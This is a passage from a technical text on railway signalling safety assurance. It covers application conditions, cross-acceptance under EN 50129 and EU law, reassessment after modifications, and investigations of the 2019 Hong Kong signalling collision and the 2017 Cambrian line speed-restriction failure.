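Lists of application conditions can be longer than necessary because, according to clause 5.3.13, some suppliers declare conditions that only describe the product or that better design could have avoided. A supplier may be tempted to write a condition instead of changing the design, because the customer then does the work. European Union rules limit how far suppliers may pass requirements on in this way. Abbott Risk Consulting advises suppliers to consider whether a design change could remove the need for a condition before they define it, and to weigh the effort and any new risks of the redesign. For example,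 the actuator's supplier could build in a timer so that interlocking suppliers would not have to provide one, but the actuator's supplier would then have to analyse how the timer could fail.

The clause also warns about conditions that lack information or are unclear because of ambiguity or language problems. For example, a technician told to "test the channels after a power failure" must decide whether a half-second dip counts. If the technician decides it does not, but the supplier intended it to, the project may record the condition as closed while the hazard remains.

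Some conditions are impossible or unreasonable to apply. A weekly inspection may seem reasonable to a supplier but be impractical if the equipment is in a tunnel that staff can enter only during short closures. *System Safety for Complex Projects* (Zerkani, 2023) describes how Crossrail, the project that built London's Elizabeth line, held workshops to examine whether staff could maintain the combined systems in the time available. The workshops found several maintenance issues that affected safety, and the project resolved most of them after the final design review.

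A condition that is wrongly recorded as met is especially dangerous, because it makes the safety case look complete. Somebody may have signed for it on the assumption that a colleague had done the work. Equipment can also show false information to the people carrying out a check. On the Cambrian line in Wales, a display wrongly showed speed restrictions as loaded for transmission to trains, according to Network Rail's *Summary of RAIB Cambrian investigation*. Evidence of the result gives better protection. For the actuator, a log showing when each test ran is stronger evidence than a form stating that somebody set the timer.

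Better analysis at the start may prevent some of these failings. Baek and Lee (2017) noted in *An Improved Method of Developing Safety-Related Application Conditions for Safety Design* that railway accidents had become less frequent but were still caused by errors in operation and maintenance and by defects in safety design. They proposed an improved way of deriving application conditions for signalling systems.

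### The scale of the work on Crossrail

Published counts of application conditions are rare, but Zerkani gives figures for similar items on Crossrail. The project reviewed and accepted 15 product safety cases and managed more than 6,000 hazards and more than 4,000 derived safety requirements. It also agreed more than 3,500 risk control actions with the organisations that would manage the infrastructure.

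Where the design could not fully control a hazard, the project asked the future operators and maintainers to take action, much as a supplier does with an application condition. A review panel oversaw these transfers. The figures cover the whole railway, including stations, tunnel ventilation and platform doors, so they do not show how many conditions a typical signalling product has.

All the contractors used one hazard database. When one contractor transferred a hazard or action to another, staff linked the two entries, and the contractor who accepted it supplied the evidence. The independent assessors could see the database online.

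Crossrail brought the railway into use in stages, so it could not wait until every part of the safety argument was complete. At each stage the project listed the unresolved dependencies and, where necessary, controlled the risk by restricting operation or arranging temporary maintenance. It eventually closed over 600 dependencies. Zerkani reports that the project did not fully appreciate how many safety issues were open until it had held many reviews, and that managing them needed dedicated staff. Some documents went through six levels of review.

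She also writes that the project could have given its station contractors a common hazard structure for a generic station and left each to add the details of its own site. This is close to the division between generic and specific safety cases in EN 50129. A common structure could have saved repeated work in a process that took some contractors years.

### Conditions as formal contracts

Most application conditions are written in prose, so people have to read and compare them. Researchers have tried to give them a stricter form. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) proposes safety contracts for the components of a factory. Each contract pairs a guarantee with the conditions that affect it. These conditions may concern the surroundings, such as the effect of lighting on a sensor, or other components, such as the availability of electrical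 power. They may also restrict how people install or operate the component.

The evidence that a component meets its contract stays in the component's own part of the safety case. The integrator of a pressure sensor, for example, can use the contract to judge whether a sensor that meets it would be good enough for the whole system.

A contract for the signal actuator would guarantee at most 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, provided that the safe down time was no more than 5 hours. A computer could compare that limit with the timer setting in every station's data and flag any station where the timer was set to 6 hours. When conditions are written as ordinary sentences, a person has to make this comparison for each station.

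Contracts become more complicated when several parts depend on one another. *Towards a Novel Approach to Railway Safety* (2025) presents SafePAM, a method that models each dependency as a conditional promise. Its case study of a next-generation train control system models five controllers that together limit a train's movement: the driver, the onboard unit, the braking system, the trackside control and the tracks. The researchers found that the conditions on these dependencies could become quite complex to model without the method. The case study shows that SafePAM can represent a realistic chain of conditions, but it does not measure whether engineers who use it miss fewer conditions.

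Two contracts can also rely on each other. Suppose the interlocking is safe only if the actuator reports its faults, and the actuator reports them only if the interlocking keeps starting the tests. An engineer then has to show that the pair starts in a safe state and that each further step keeps it there, because citing each guarantee as proof of the other would be circular.

Contracts from different suppliers are easier to combine if they use the same names for hazards. Europe's Rail, the EU's railway research partnership, plans to develop a shared hazard database, based on lists already in use in Europe, and generic design safety cases at different levels (*PRAMS Info*, 2025). Suppliers could then link their conditions to common entries in the database, and integrators would spend less time working out whether two descriptions refer to the same hazard.

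Formal contracts help least with the conditions passed on to the maintainer. Software can confirm that a station's manual contains the rule for testing signals by hand, but the railway needs test logs and inspections to check whether maintainers follow it.

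## Cross-acceptance: reusing one authority's approval elsewhere

Cross-acceptance means that once one authority has accepted a product, other authorities accept it without further assessment. A supplier whose interlocking has satisfied one railway can then sell it to a second without paying for the same assessment again. European railways want compatible systems built to common standards. In the introduction to the 2026 edition of EN 50129, CENELEC concludes that national duty holders therefore need to cross-accept each other's safety approvals.

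The same introduction limits cross-acceptance to generic products and generic applications, and excludes specific applications. A signal actuator's design, fault analysis and type tests can be reused because they apply to every copy of it. A station's layout data, installation records and site tests describe only that station, so another railway can't rely on them. Even for a generic product, "without further assessment" covers only the generic evidence, and the second railway still needs its own specific safety case.

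Coenraad (2005) recalled that a technical committee of signal engineers had addressed the basis for cross-acceptance more than ten years earlier, and that some countries practised it before EN 50129 existed. In 2005, approval processes still differed across Europe and cross-acceptance was not yet common.

### Moving a product to a new environment

Experience with EN 50129 showed that cross-acceptance needed more explanation, so CENELEC published a guide, *CLC/TR 50506-1:2007*, in May 2007. It calls the original setting the native environment and the new one the target environment. The aim is to find the fastest route into the target environment for a product that already performs reliably and safely in its native one. The guide assumes that the two environments have enough in common for the product to work in both without significant changes.

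Cross-acceptance begins after the original approval, as a branch of the EN 50126 life cycle with its own planning, safety assurance and approval. It includes a specification, a safety case for cross-acceptance, field testing and a compliance report.

Suppose the supplier of the signal actuator in the earlier example wants to sell it to a railway in a colder country. The supplier first describes both environments in the same terms and looks for differences. The details in this table are invented.

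| Feature | Native environment | Target environment | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 230 volts | 230 volts | Reuse the existing evidence |
| Lowest temperature | −25 °C | −40 °C | Repeat the cold tests or require heated cabinets |
| Time staff need to turn a faulty signal red | 30 minutes | 2 hours | Change the application condition on testing |
| Signal lights | Steady | Steady and flashing | Develop and assess a new function, or do without flashing lights |

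The third difference affects the calculation behind the product's guarantee of at most 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The calculation allows 5 hours from a fault to a red signal. On the target railway, with tests every 4.5 hours, this could take 6.5 hours, which would raise the rate to 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The supplier can restore the guarantee by requiring a test at least every 3 hours.

The adapted safety case keeps the original evidence where nothing relevant has changed. It adds the new cold tests, the new condition, and an argument that these deal with the differences. Adaptation would not be enough for flashing lights, because the original fault analysis did not cover a lamp that is supposed to go dark every second.

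Field testing can reveal differences missing from the table, such as electrical interference from local trains, but it is poor evidence for a very low failure rate. Running 100 actuators on the target railway for a year would give 876,000 hours of operation. A product that failed dangerously a hundred times more often than its target allows would still have about a 92% chance of completing that trial without a dangerous failure. The argument about the rate therefore has to rest on the analysis and its assumptions.

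Finally, the compliance report would list the evidence for each of the target railway's requirements and show which evidence is new and which comes from the native environment.

A product's architecture also affects how easily its approval can be reused elsewhere. The trade magazine Rail Engineer lists separating generic software from application software, and programs from data, among the issues to settle for cross-acceptance.

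CENELEC withdrew the guide in October 2018, shortly before the new edition of EN 50129 appeared. Comparing environments is still necessary because European Union law makes recognition of an earlier assessment depend on it.

### Mutual recognition in EU law

The duty to respect another body's assessment comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which sets out a common safety method for assessing the risks of changes to the railway. The proposer, such as a railway or manufacturer, manages those risks. If the change meets a legal test of significance, an independent assessment body examines the proposer's work and writes a safety assessment report.

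Under Article 15(5), once a system or part of a system has been accepted through this process, no other assessment body that assesses the same system may call that report into question. Recognition requires a demonstration that the railway will use the system under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions as before. The earlier assessment must also have used equivalent criteria for deciding what risk is acceptable.

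"The same conditions" is stricter than the 2007 guide, which allowed for some differences. Read literally, Article 15(5) would not protect the actuator's original report for use on the colder railway. An assessor there would probably still use the parts unaffected by the climate and the slower staff, but the article would not require it.

The regulation offers another route for systems that are only similar. Under point 2.4 of Annex I, a proposer can compare the new system with a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use. The reference system must have similar functions, interfaces and conditions of use, and must still qualify for approval in the country where the change will take place. Where the two systems differ, the proposer must show that the new one is at least as safe. This route lets a project reuse earlier judgements about risk, but the project still needs its own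 assessment.

Under Article 15(3), a national safety authority may not ask for additional checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk.

In return, the regulation normally requires an assessment body to be accredited or officially recognised against ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, and against extra criteria for railway work. If the result doesn't need to be recognised in other countries, Article 12 lets the national authority relax some of these requirements, but not those on competence, independence and impartiality. A supplier that uses this cheaper option for its first customer may have to pay for another assessment before it can export.

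### Common targets for failures

Annex I sets common design targets for electronic systems, because mutual recognition would be of little use if every country could demand a different failure rate. If a function's failure could directly cause an accident that typically affects many people and kills several, the target is at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. If the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the target is at most 10⁻⁷. The European Union Agency for Railways expects these targets to help countries recognise each other's technical systems.

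These are the strictest targets that anyone can require for mutual recognition. A country can still require more through a formally notified national rule if this is necessary to maintain its existing level of safety. A proposer can use a less demanding target by showing that it would maintain the existing level of safety in the country concerned. A product designed to a less demanding target may be harder to export, because the argument for that target depends on one country's railway.

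Like EN 50129, the regulation requires more than meeting the numerical target. The supplier must also control systematic faults through suitable processes and pass the application conditions to whoever is responsible for integrating the product safely.

### Fixing the interface in advance

Signalling has more specific rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1695* (2023) established the current technical specification for interoperability for control-command and signalling. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026) replaced its annexes, which contain the technical rules. These rules divide signalling into an on-board subsystem and a trackside subsystem.

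Under point 4.2.1, neither subsystem may export requirements to the other beyond those in the specification, or to any other part of the railway, such as the rolling stock, beyond those in that part's own specification. For example, if a supplier finds that its trackside equipment is safe only when trains report their position more often than the specification requires, it may not make this an application condition for every train. It has to change its own design or find another way to control the hazard.

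Like the safety contracts described earlier, the specification fixes in advance what each side may assume about the other. This greatly reduces the number of arguments needed. If 20 types of on-board equipment had to work with 30 trackside systems, and every pair needed its own agreement, there would be 600 agreements. With a common interface, suppliers would need only 50 arguments, each showing that one product meets the specification. Suppliers can still set conditions for the people who maintain their equipment, and point 4.2.20 requires manufacturers to specify the maintenance it needs.

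ETCS safety requirements are stricter for on-board equipment than for trackside equipment. For the hazard that a train exceeds the speed or distance limits given to ETCS, the tolerable rate of random failures is 10⁻⁹ per hour each for on-board and trackside equipment. On-board equipment must meet its requirements in full, but trackside equipment may meet less stringent ones if, together with compliant trains, it achieves the safety level the service needs. This makes sense because a train, unlike a trackside installation, may run on many railways.

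The specification also removes a duplicate assessment. The CENELEC standards require a project to have an independent safety assessor, and Regulation 402/2013 requires it to have an assessment body. When an ETCS project uses the listed standards to comply with the regulation, the assessment body does both jobs under point 4.2.1.1.

### Why certified trains still need checks

A common interface works only if the specification is complete and everyone implements it compatibly. In the recitals to the 2023 regulation, the European Commission accepts that certification cannot always prevent a subsystem from repeatedly failing to work as intended when a train meets a particular trackside installation. It therefore requires compatibility checks between trains and trackside equipment, one set for ETCS and another for radio. The 2026 annex treats these checks as a matter of technical compatibility,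 not safety. For example, a train that brakes for no reason whenever it passes a certain balise could fail such a check even though it stops safely.

The ETCS checks work as follows:

1. The infrastructure manager groups together the lines that need the same checks. For each check it defines the criteria for passing and whether to carry it out in a laboratory or on the track.
2. The European Union Agency for Railways publishes the sets of checks.
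3. The supplier of the on-board equipment issues a statement of the results that hold however a customer configures the equipment.
4. The applicant for a particular train or type of train covers the remaining checks for the lines concerned. It issues a second statement that includes any conditions and, if the parties have agreed, how the affected party will manage them.

The supplier's statement and the train's statement divide the evidence much as generic and specific safety cases do, except that the specific case here concerns equipment that moves between railways. A notified body, an organisation that verifies compliance with EU specifications, assesses the check reports behind both statements.

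The rules let applicants reuse results. Tests on a representative configuration can be valid for several others. If the infrastructure manager changes the checks, an unmodified train needs only the new or updated ones. Results from an older national procedure can also count if the infrastructure manager declares that procedure equivalent. The rules require no checks on an existing ETCS line if the infrastructure manager has defined none, so the absence of checks does not show that every train will work there.

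The checks have lasted for years, although the Commission calls them a temporary measure. The infrastructure managers' association EIM summarised the previous specification in *Control Command and Signalling*, which gives a deadline of 16 January 2020 for submitting the first definitions. The 2023 regulation set a new deadline of 28 March 2024 for lines already in operation and gave the Agency until June 2024 to analyse how to phase out the checks. The 2026 annex keeps the checks, though their number is expected to fall.

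### What cross-acceptance can save

The possible saving depends mainly on how different the target environments are. Let *C* be the cost of fully assessing a generic product, *p* the extra cost of preparing the first safety case for use abroad, and *d* the cost of assessing the differences in each later country. For *n* countries, separate assessments cost *nC*, while cross-acceptance costs

*C* + *p* + (*n* − 1) × *d*

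With invented figures of €1 million for *C*, €200,000 for *p* and €300,000 for *d*, approval in five countries would cost €2.4 million instead of €5 million. If the differences cost €900,000 to assess in each country, the total would be €4.8 million, and almost all of the saving would disappear. A supplier that never sold the product abroad would lose the €200,000. Each railway would still have to pay for its own specific application, with or without cross-acceptance.

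Experience suggests that the differences have been expensive to remove. Coenraad found that approval processes were still not unified, and the compatibility checks show that common specifications have not fully solved the problem. In the Agency's own review of the common safety methods, *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*, Michiels and Spanhoff (2025) also report that the railway sector still struggles to apply risk-based standards after 20 years of EU legislation meant to encourage them. These observations explain why savings may be smaller than the formula predicts, but they do not measure what suppliers have saved.

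### Different operating rules and untested assumptions

One objection to cross-acceptance is that railways operate identical equipment under different rules. A product's safety case might assume that a driver whose display fails will stop and call the signaller. On a railway where drivers may continue slowly and watch for obstacles, the same failure creates a different hazard. An assessor who looks only at the product will not notice this hazard, because the product is the same on both railways.

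The law partly addresses this. Recognition depends on the operational conditions being the same, so the proposer should discover any difference in operating rules when trying to demonstrate that they match. The proposer is also responsible for integrating the product safely into the railway as a whole, wherever the proposer draws the boundary of the system under assessment. In the longer term the Commission wants to harmonise the engineering and operating rules, and the Agency's 2024 analysis was also to cover this. Until the rules are harmonised, each project has to find the differences itself.

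A more serious worry is that assessors will accept an earlier report without testing its assumptions. This happened in Wales, where a project relied on a French assessment before the Cambrian line failure of 2017. Article 15(5) could encourage this, because under it the second assessment body must not question the first. The proposer also usually appoints the assessment body, so it has a reason to prefer one that asks for little extra work.

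Defenders of the system can reply that the second assessor can accept a report's conclusions without assuming that they apply to the new railway. The assessor can check whether the new railway meets the conditions the original fault analysis relied on, without reopening that analysis. The regulation supports this check by requiring the proposer to document every assumption that matters for integration, operation or maintenance, and by requiring the assessment report to state its scope and limitations. Where the technical specification requires the risk assessment, the notified body may also refuse to accept the proposer's declaration of safety if it documents its doubts about the assumptions.

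This reply is convincing for assumptions that somebody wrote down, but weaker for those the first team never noticed. A full new assessment might miss them too, but it would give people who know the second railway a chance to ask different questions. Reuse can also spread one mistake to many railways. The regulation therefore requires anyone who learns that their safety measure is inadequate to warn the other users they know of, including those with systems already in service.

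Mutual recognition also relies on assessors working to similar standards. National bodies monitor the assessors they have recognised, and the Agency organises peer reviews among those bodies. Railway associations still wanted more consistency, and in EIM's *Sector letter to DG MOVE on ERA CSM Review Vision Document* (2025) they asked the Commission to harmonise the assessment bodies' methods and give their existing cooperation group a place in the regulation.

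Regulation 402/2013 remains in force, but a revision is coming. *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026), by the Swedish transport authority Transportstyrelsen, describes a meeting of the EU's railway committee on 24 June 2026. One member state complained that the coordination and monitoring of assessment bodies had no clear legal basis. The Commission replied that the state's proposed amendment went beyond the scope of the review, but agreed that the assessment bodies' work could be examined. It then added an analysis of their role to the Agency's draft mandate, which the committee endorsed by consensus.

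## Reassessment after a modification

An approval covers one version of a product or system, but railways keep signalling in service for many years. In that time suppliers replace obsolete components and correct software, and railways alter their tracks. Clause 8.3 of CENELEC's 2018 text sets out what has to happen:

1. Somebody assesses every change request for its effect on safety, using the relevant safety documents. This includes requests made for other reasons, such as cost or punctuality.
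2. If the change could affect the safety of the system, its neighbours or the environment, the project repeats the appropriate part of the life cycle.
3. The project controls the change by the same quality, safety management and technical criteria as a new design.
4. The project updates the safety case and all other relevant documents, or adds supplements to them.

Under clause 5.3.5, the work restarts at whichever phase the change first affects. A supplier that swaps a resistor for a slightly different one might return to the design phase, whereas a new type of signal indication would take the project back to the system requirements.

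A small change has to meet the criteria for a new design because modification errors can cause systematic faults (annex A.3). A one-line correction to SIL 4 software therefore needs the same separation between designer, verifier and validator as the original program.

The first step, assessing the effect of the change, matters most. Clause 8.3 gives no method for it, and an engineer who wrongly concludes that the change has no effect will end the process there.

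### Configuration or modification

An engineer who sets up a new station by the approved process is configuring the generic system, and its safety case already covers that work. A modification is a change that the safety case does not cover. When an integrator fine-tunes a foundation model, the same question arises of whether the model's safety case covers the change.

The same work can count as configuration for the generic application safety case and as a modification for the specific one. For example, when a station gains a siding, its engineers prepare new layout data with the approved tools, so the generic case stays the same. But the station itself has changed, so its specific case needs the new data, the checks on that data and the results of new site tests.

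If the station also needs flashing signals, which the generic interlocking does not support, the supplier has to modify the generic application. Upgrading the tool that prepares site data also modifies the generic application, even if the interlocking's hardware and software stay the same. A fault in the new tool could affect every station configured with it.

Whether a change counts as configuration or needs a new argument depends on what the supplier has justified in advance. If the generic case allows a timer setting of up to 4.5 hours, a change from 3 hours to 4 is configuration, but a change to 6 hours needs a new argument. A supplier can reduce the number of later modifications by justifying a wider range at the start, but this requires more analysis and testing before the first sale.

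### From one product to forty sites

For example, a component in the signal actuator goes out of production, and the supplier issues version 2 with a substitute. Each channel now develops a dangerous fault at a rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ per hour instead of 10⁻⁵. If the equipment needs *T* hours to deal with a fault, the combined rate of dangerous failures is

2 × (1.25 × 10⁻⁵)² × *T* = 3.125 × 10⁻¹⁰ × *T*

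To keep the guarantee of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, *T* can be no more than 3.2 hours, compared with 5 hours for version 1. The supplier revises the product safety case and tightens the application condition, so tests must now start at least every 2 hours 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours 30 minutes. Staff still have 30 minutes to turn a faulty signal red, which makes *T* 3 hours and the rate 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

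Three generic applications use the actuator, at forty sites in all. Engineers therefore have 44 safety cases to check: one for the product, three for the generic applications and forty for the sites.

| Generic application | Sites | Current arrangement | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stations | 18 | Common software starts a test every 2 hours and keeps the signal red if automatic testing is off | Install version 2. Revise the generic case and record the new version in each site's case |
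| Large stations | 14 | Site data set the timer to 4 hours, and staff may test by hand | Install version 2. Revise the generic case, and change the timer and maintenance instructions at each site |
| Level crossings | 8 | Site data set the timer to 4 hours | Keep version 1 and leave all the cases unchanged |

The engineers revise 35 of the 44 cases, but only the 14 large stations need new data. All 32 sites that install version 2 need installation records and site tests.

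Engineers can use the assumptions and guarantees to work out where rework can stop. If a new version adds no conditions and guarantees at least as much, the arguments built on it remain valid. Version 2 keeps the guarantee but has a stricter condition, so engineers must follow the change upward until they reach a system that already meets the condition. That system is the generic application for small stations and the individual site for large ones. If the designers of the large-station interlocking had set the test interval in the common software, one software revision could have replaced 14 changes to site data.

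This shortcut works only for properties that somebody wrote down. A test on version 2 might hold the signal at red for three seconds instead of one. If no guarantee covers this delay, an interlocking designed for one second could report a fault at every test, and frustrated staff might switch the tests off.

Whether existing sites need the new version also depends on the reason for the change. The level crossings can keep version 1 because it is still safe under its original conditions. If the supplier had issued version 2 to correct a dangerous fault, all forty sites would need it, and the railway might have to restrict trains in the meantime. The supplier would also have to know where every copy was installed. A change made to the product in France did not reach the Cambrian line in Wales.

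### Versions and editions

With two versions of the actuator in use, a technician could repair a level crossing with a version 2 spare and leave the timer at 4 hours. The signal would appear to work normally, but the rate of dangerous failures would rise to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, above the guaranteed maximum.

Several rules in CENELEC's 2018 text help prevent such mixtures. Under clause 7.1, a safety case reissued after a change or reconfiguration refers to a delivery sheet or release note that records the complete configuration and lists the current and previous versions of everything that changed. The safety case also identifies the generic versions it relies on and the compatible versions of software and site data. Under clause 5.3.10, test reports record the versions of the hardware, software, data and tools. Without this information, nobody could tell which old test results still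 apply.

The standard also changes during the life of a system. A project that modifies existing equipment normally follows the current standards. Under clause 7.2, it may in exceptional cases keep to the editions used for the original design if the original approval accepted them. The project must also show that the latest editions would force further changes to existing equipment or make the modification disproportionately expensive.

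The 2026 edition does not necessarily apply to systems accepted before the withdrawal date of 31 May 2029, but it does apply to later modifications of them, so far as reasonably practicable. In a note on the edition's scope, CENELEC accepts that a partly modified system may no longer comply with any single edition. For example, if a supplier replaces the communications module of an older interlocking in 2030, the module may comply with the 2026 edition and the rest with the 2018 edition. The safety case must then show which part meets which edition, and the engineers must still show that the parts are safe together.

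### The EU test for a significant change

EU law has a separate threshold for requiring an independent assessment. Under Article 4 of Regulation 402/2013, the proposer first considers whether a change affects safety at all. If it does, and no notified national rule settles the matter, the proposer uses expert judgement and six criteria to decide whether the change is significant:

- *Failure consequence:* the credible worst case if the changed system fails, taking account of safety barriers outside it.
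- *Novelty:* whether the change is new to the railway sector or only to the organisation making it.
- *Complexity:* how complicated the change is.
- *Monitoring:* whether the organisation would be unable to monitor the change throughout its life and intervene.
- *Reversibility:* whether the organisation would be unable to go back to the earlier system.
- *Additionality:* what the change amounts to when combined with other recent safety-related changes that the proposer judged not significant.

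If the change is not significant, the proposer has to document that decision, and clause 8.3 of the standard still applies.

Substituting the component in the actuator would probably not count as a significant change. The worst case is a collision, but the technology is familiar, the change is simple, the test logs allow monitoring and the railway can refit version 1. Another proposer might disagree, because the regulation gives no weights or scores. The proposer also has a financial reason to avoid the independent assessment. One way to avoid it is to divide a large change into small ones, which the sixth criterion guards against.

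### Security patches

A security flaw can require a change within days, because attackers may exploit it as soon as they learn of it. However, any update to safety-related software first goes through development, testing, validation and approval. CENELEC acknowledges this conflict in a note to clause 6.4 of the 2018 text but does not resolve it.

A railway cannot easily calculate whether leaving a system unpatched is riskier than patching it hastily. It can estimate how long approval will take, but CENELEC considers it infeasible to put probabilities on security threats or systematic errors, so both risks are matters of judgement.

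Good architecture reduces the conflict. If a separate gateway protects the interlocking from outside networks, engineers can patch the gateway without touching the interlocking's software. They must first have shown that no fault in the gateway can make the interlocking unsafe, and that argument must still hold after each patch. A generic safety case could also justify a process for installing certain kinds of patch, so that later patches of those kinds would need less work. When the flaw is in the safety software, the railway may have to disconnect remote access until the corrected version is ready. For bought-in equipment, the standard suggests disabling automatic updates, which prevents unexpected changes but delays security fixes.

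The 2026 edition still leaves the detailed cybersecurity requirements to other standards, including CLC/TS 50701 for railways.

### How engineers analyse changes in practice

*An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) presents the broadest evidence on how people assess changes. Its web questionnaire drew 97 valid responses from people who provide, check or request safety evidence. They worked in 28 countries and 16 fields, including railways, and used 47 safety standards between them.

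Survey respondents most often analysed the impact of changes during development, starting from changes to system specifications, and did so entirely by hand. Nobody reported a commercial tool that covered every type of evidence, and inadequate tools were the difficulty they reported most often. The survey also suggested that organisations should manage changes to safety cases better. De la Vara and colleagues point out that a safety case typically contains hundreds of references to other documents, which keep changing. Checking 44 such cases by hand would therefore be much more work than the actuator example suggests.

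Better tools may not be enough. *Survey on Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis in Practice*, a more detailed report on the same survey, found that neither experience nor automation seemed to do much to help people avoid the difficulties.

The respondents were volunteers from many industries, so the results do not show how well railway engineers analyse changes or how often they miss an effect. Detailed guidance seems to be lacking across industries. In later work, Cârlan and colleagues describe how ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, and UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, divide the work after a change into an impact analysis and an update of the safety case. They found no standard in any field that gives concrete techniques for this work.

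### The collision in Hong Kong

At 2.44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, two trains without passengers collided on a crossover near Central station in Hong Kong during a drill with a new signalling system. The impact damaged three cars of one train and derailed part of the other. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day. In its *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), the government's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD) traced the collision to a software modification made in July 2017.

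The railway operator, MTR, had hired a joint venture of Alstom and Thales to replace the signalling. Computers called zone controllers kept trains apart and were supposed to let only one train at a time onto a crossover. Each control area had three. The second always held the same data as the first and could take over immediately. The third would take over if both failed. To avoid copying corrupted data from the others, it was supposed to receive only some of their data and re-create the rest after taking over.

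In June 2017 the contractor discovered that the software was copying everything to the third controller. According to the report of MTR's investigation panel, which the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019) reproduces, the team that corrected this made three errors:

- It stopped copying the data that protect crossovers but left this out of the development documents.
- It made a programming error that prevented the third controller from re-creating those data.
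- It allowed the third controller to take charge without them.

The documents listed other types of data that the software would no longer copy. Anyone assessing the change from those documents would have had no reason to look at crossovers. The first step of clause 8.3 relies on an accurate description of the change, and here the description was incomplete.

Reuse of test results also helped to hide the fault. All three controllers ran the same software, and a hardware plug set each one's role, so the contractor did not repeat the simulations it had run on the common software for the third controller. That might have been reasonable before July 2017, but after the modification the software behaved differently in the third controller, and the earlier results no longer covered it. EMSD found that neither the factory tests nor the site tests had fully checked conflicting routes after a failure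 of the first two controllers.

The drill simulated that failure with 34 trains. Staff switched off the first controller and then the second, and the third took over with no data for the crossover. It cleared two conflicting routes. One driver saw the other train and applied the emergency brake, but too late to avoid a collision.

MTR's independent safety assessor had been raising concerns since October 2018. In February 2019, and again less than two weeks before the collision, the assessor doubted that the system fully complied with international standards and judged the chance of an unsafe event unacceptably high. But the assessor's task was to judge readiness for passenger service and did not include the tests. The contractor had issued a specific application safety case with restrictions and later amended it by memo. From October 2018, the contractor's documents set no limit on the number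 of trains when the third controller took over. A consultancy hired by EMSD found the safety case and certificate for the drill unclear and impossible to trace. It concluded that the safety analysis had gaps because of the third controller and that the work did not meet EN 50128 or EN 50129, both required by the contract.

MTR's panel concluded that MTR had no clear reason to stop the drills, because the assessor had identified no specific unsafe condition and had not asked for a halt. EMSD's experts also found that nobody had clearly advised MTR to stop. That is fair about the crossover, but the assessor's doubts were about the process that had produced all the software, and MTR could have responded by limiting the number of trains or keeping them far apart. EMSD accepted the panel's account of the cause but said that MTR should have avoided relying too much on its contractor, especially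 with a non-standard design.

That design was not part of the supplier's normal product. EMSD called the third controller "unique and non-standard", and no MTR line in service had one. But it may not have been limited to this line. MTR had requested it in order to meet strict availability targets, under a contract to replace the signalling on seven lines. The Tsuen Wan Line, where the trains collided, was the first of the seven (Hong Kong Legislative Council, 2021). The other lines could have received the same fault if the drill had not exposed it.

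The supplier had modified an established product for one customer, and evidence from other railways could not support the new part. Felix Schmid, a professor of railway engineering who advised EMSD, considered the third controller and the introduction of radio-based train control on a working railway to each be a major change. He found that those involved had not realised how critical the combination was.

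An addition made specially for MTR also caused a problem on another Hong Kong line, the East Rail Line. According to the International Railway Journal's *Hong Kong East Rail Line signalling upgrade to launch following review*, a new software link gave controllers extra information about train faults but overloaded part of the system. The overload could have sent a train along the wrong route behind the train in front. MTR postponed the launch the day before it was due.

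After the collision, MTR suspended all train tests of the new signalling. The contractor replaced the software team, and MTR extended the independent safety assessor's work to cover tests on the track. In February 2026, MTR announced that the system would start on the Tsuen Wan Line on 15 March, as RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system to go live Mar 15* (2026) reported. By then each train had completed at least 200 kilometres of test runs over 18 months.

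## The Cambrian line failure of 2017: a reused product without its own safety case

On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains on the Cambrian lines in Wales ran without the temporary speed restrictions that protected people at level crossings, but there was no accident. The fault was in the signalling system's original design, unlike the Hong Kong fault, which a supplier introduced by modifying an established product. The Cambrian system's supplier had removed the danger from the French version but not from the Welsh one. The fullest account is RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

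### Four trains without speed restrictions

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli. Since 2011 they have had Britain's pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System, which includes ETCS. The radio block centre, a computer at Machynlleth, sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed by radio. The train displays both to the driver and enforces the speed. There are no lineside signals, and no lineside signs for temporary speed restrictions.

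Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October, the equipment on a train requested a stretch of track that it had already released. The radio block centre restarted itself, as it was designed to do after such a conflict and as it did 10 to 12 times a year. The restart erased the seven temporary restrictions in force, and a connected system that should have reloaded them did not. The signallers let trains run again at about 11.19 p.m. because their display showed all seven as loaded.

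The drivers of the first three trains the next morning reported nothing. At about 10.02 a.m. the fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. Network Rail had imposed the restriction in 2014 so that people using a level crossing would have enough warning of approaching trains. For example, someone who can see 200 metres along the track has 24 seconds' warning of a train at 30 km/h but only 9 seconds at 80 km/h. The fourth train's driver then reported a fault, and a technician found that no train was receiving the restrictions.

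Several restarts failed to fix the problem. A support engineer from the supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), then advised the technician to delete the stored restrictions and re-enter them by hand. Normal service resumed at 3.50 p.m., but the recovery had destroyed data that could have confirmed the cause. Modern Railways reported that RAIB opened its own investigation because the supplier had not identified the cause. Few of the original design records could be found, so Hitachi's engineers had to work out from the software itself how the system operated. They then reproduced the failure on a replica in a French laboratory.

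### How one fault defeated both protections

The system that should have reloaded the restrictions is called GEST, from its French initials. Signallers enter restrictions at a GEST terminal, and a GEST server passes them to the radio block centre. The radio block centre sends back the restrictions it holds, and the server compares them with what the signallers entered. The terminal shows a green flag for each restriction that matches and a red one for any that does not.

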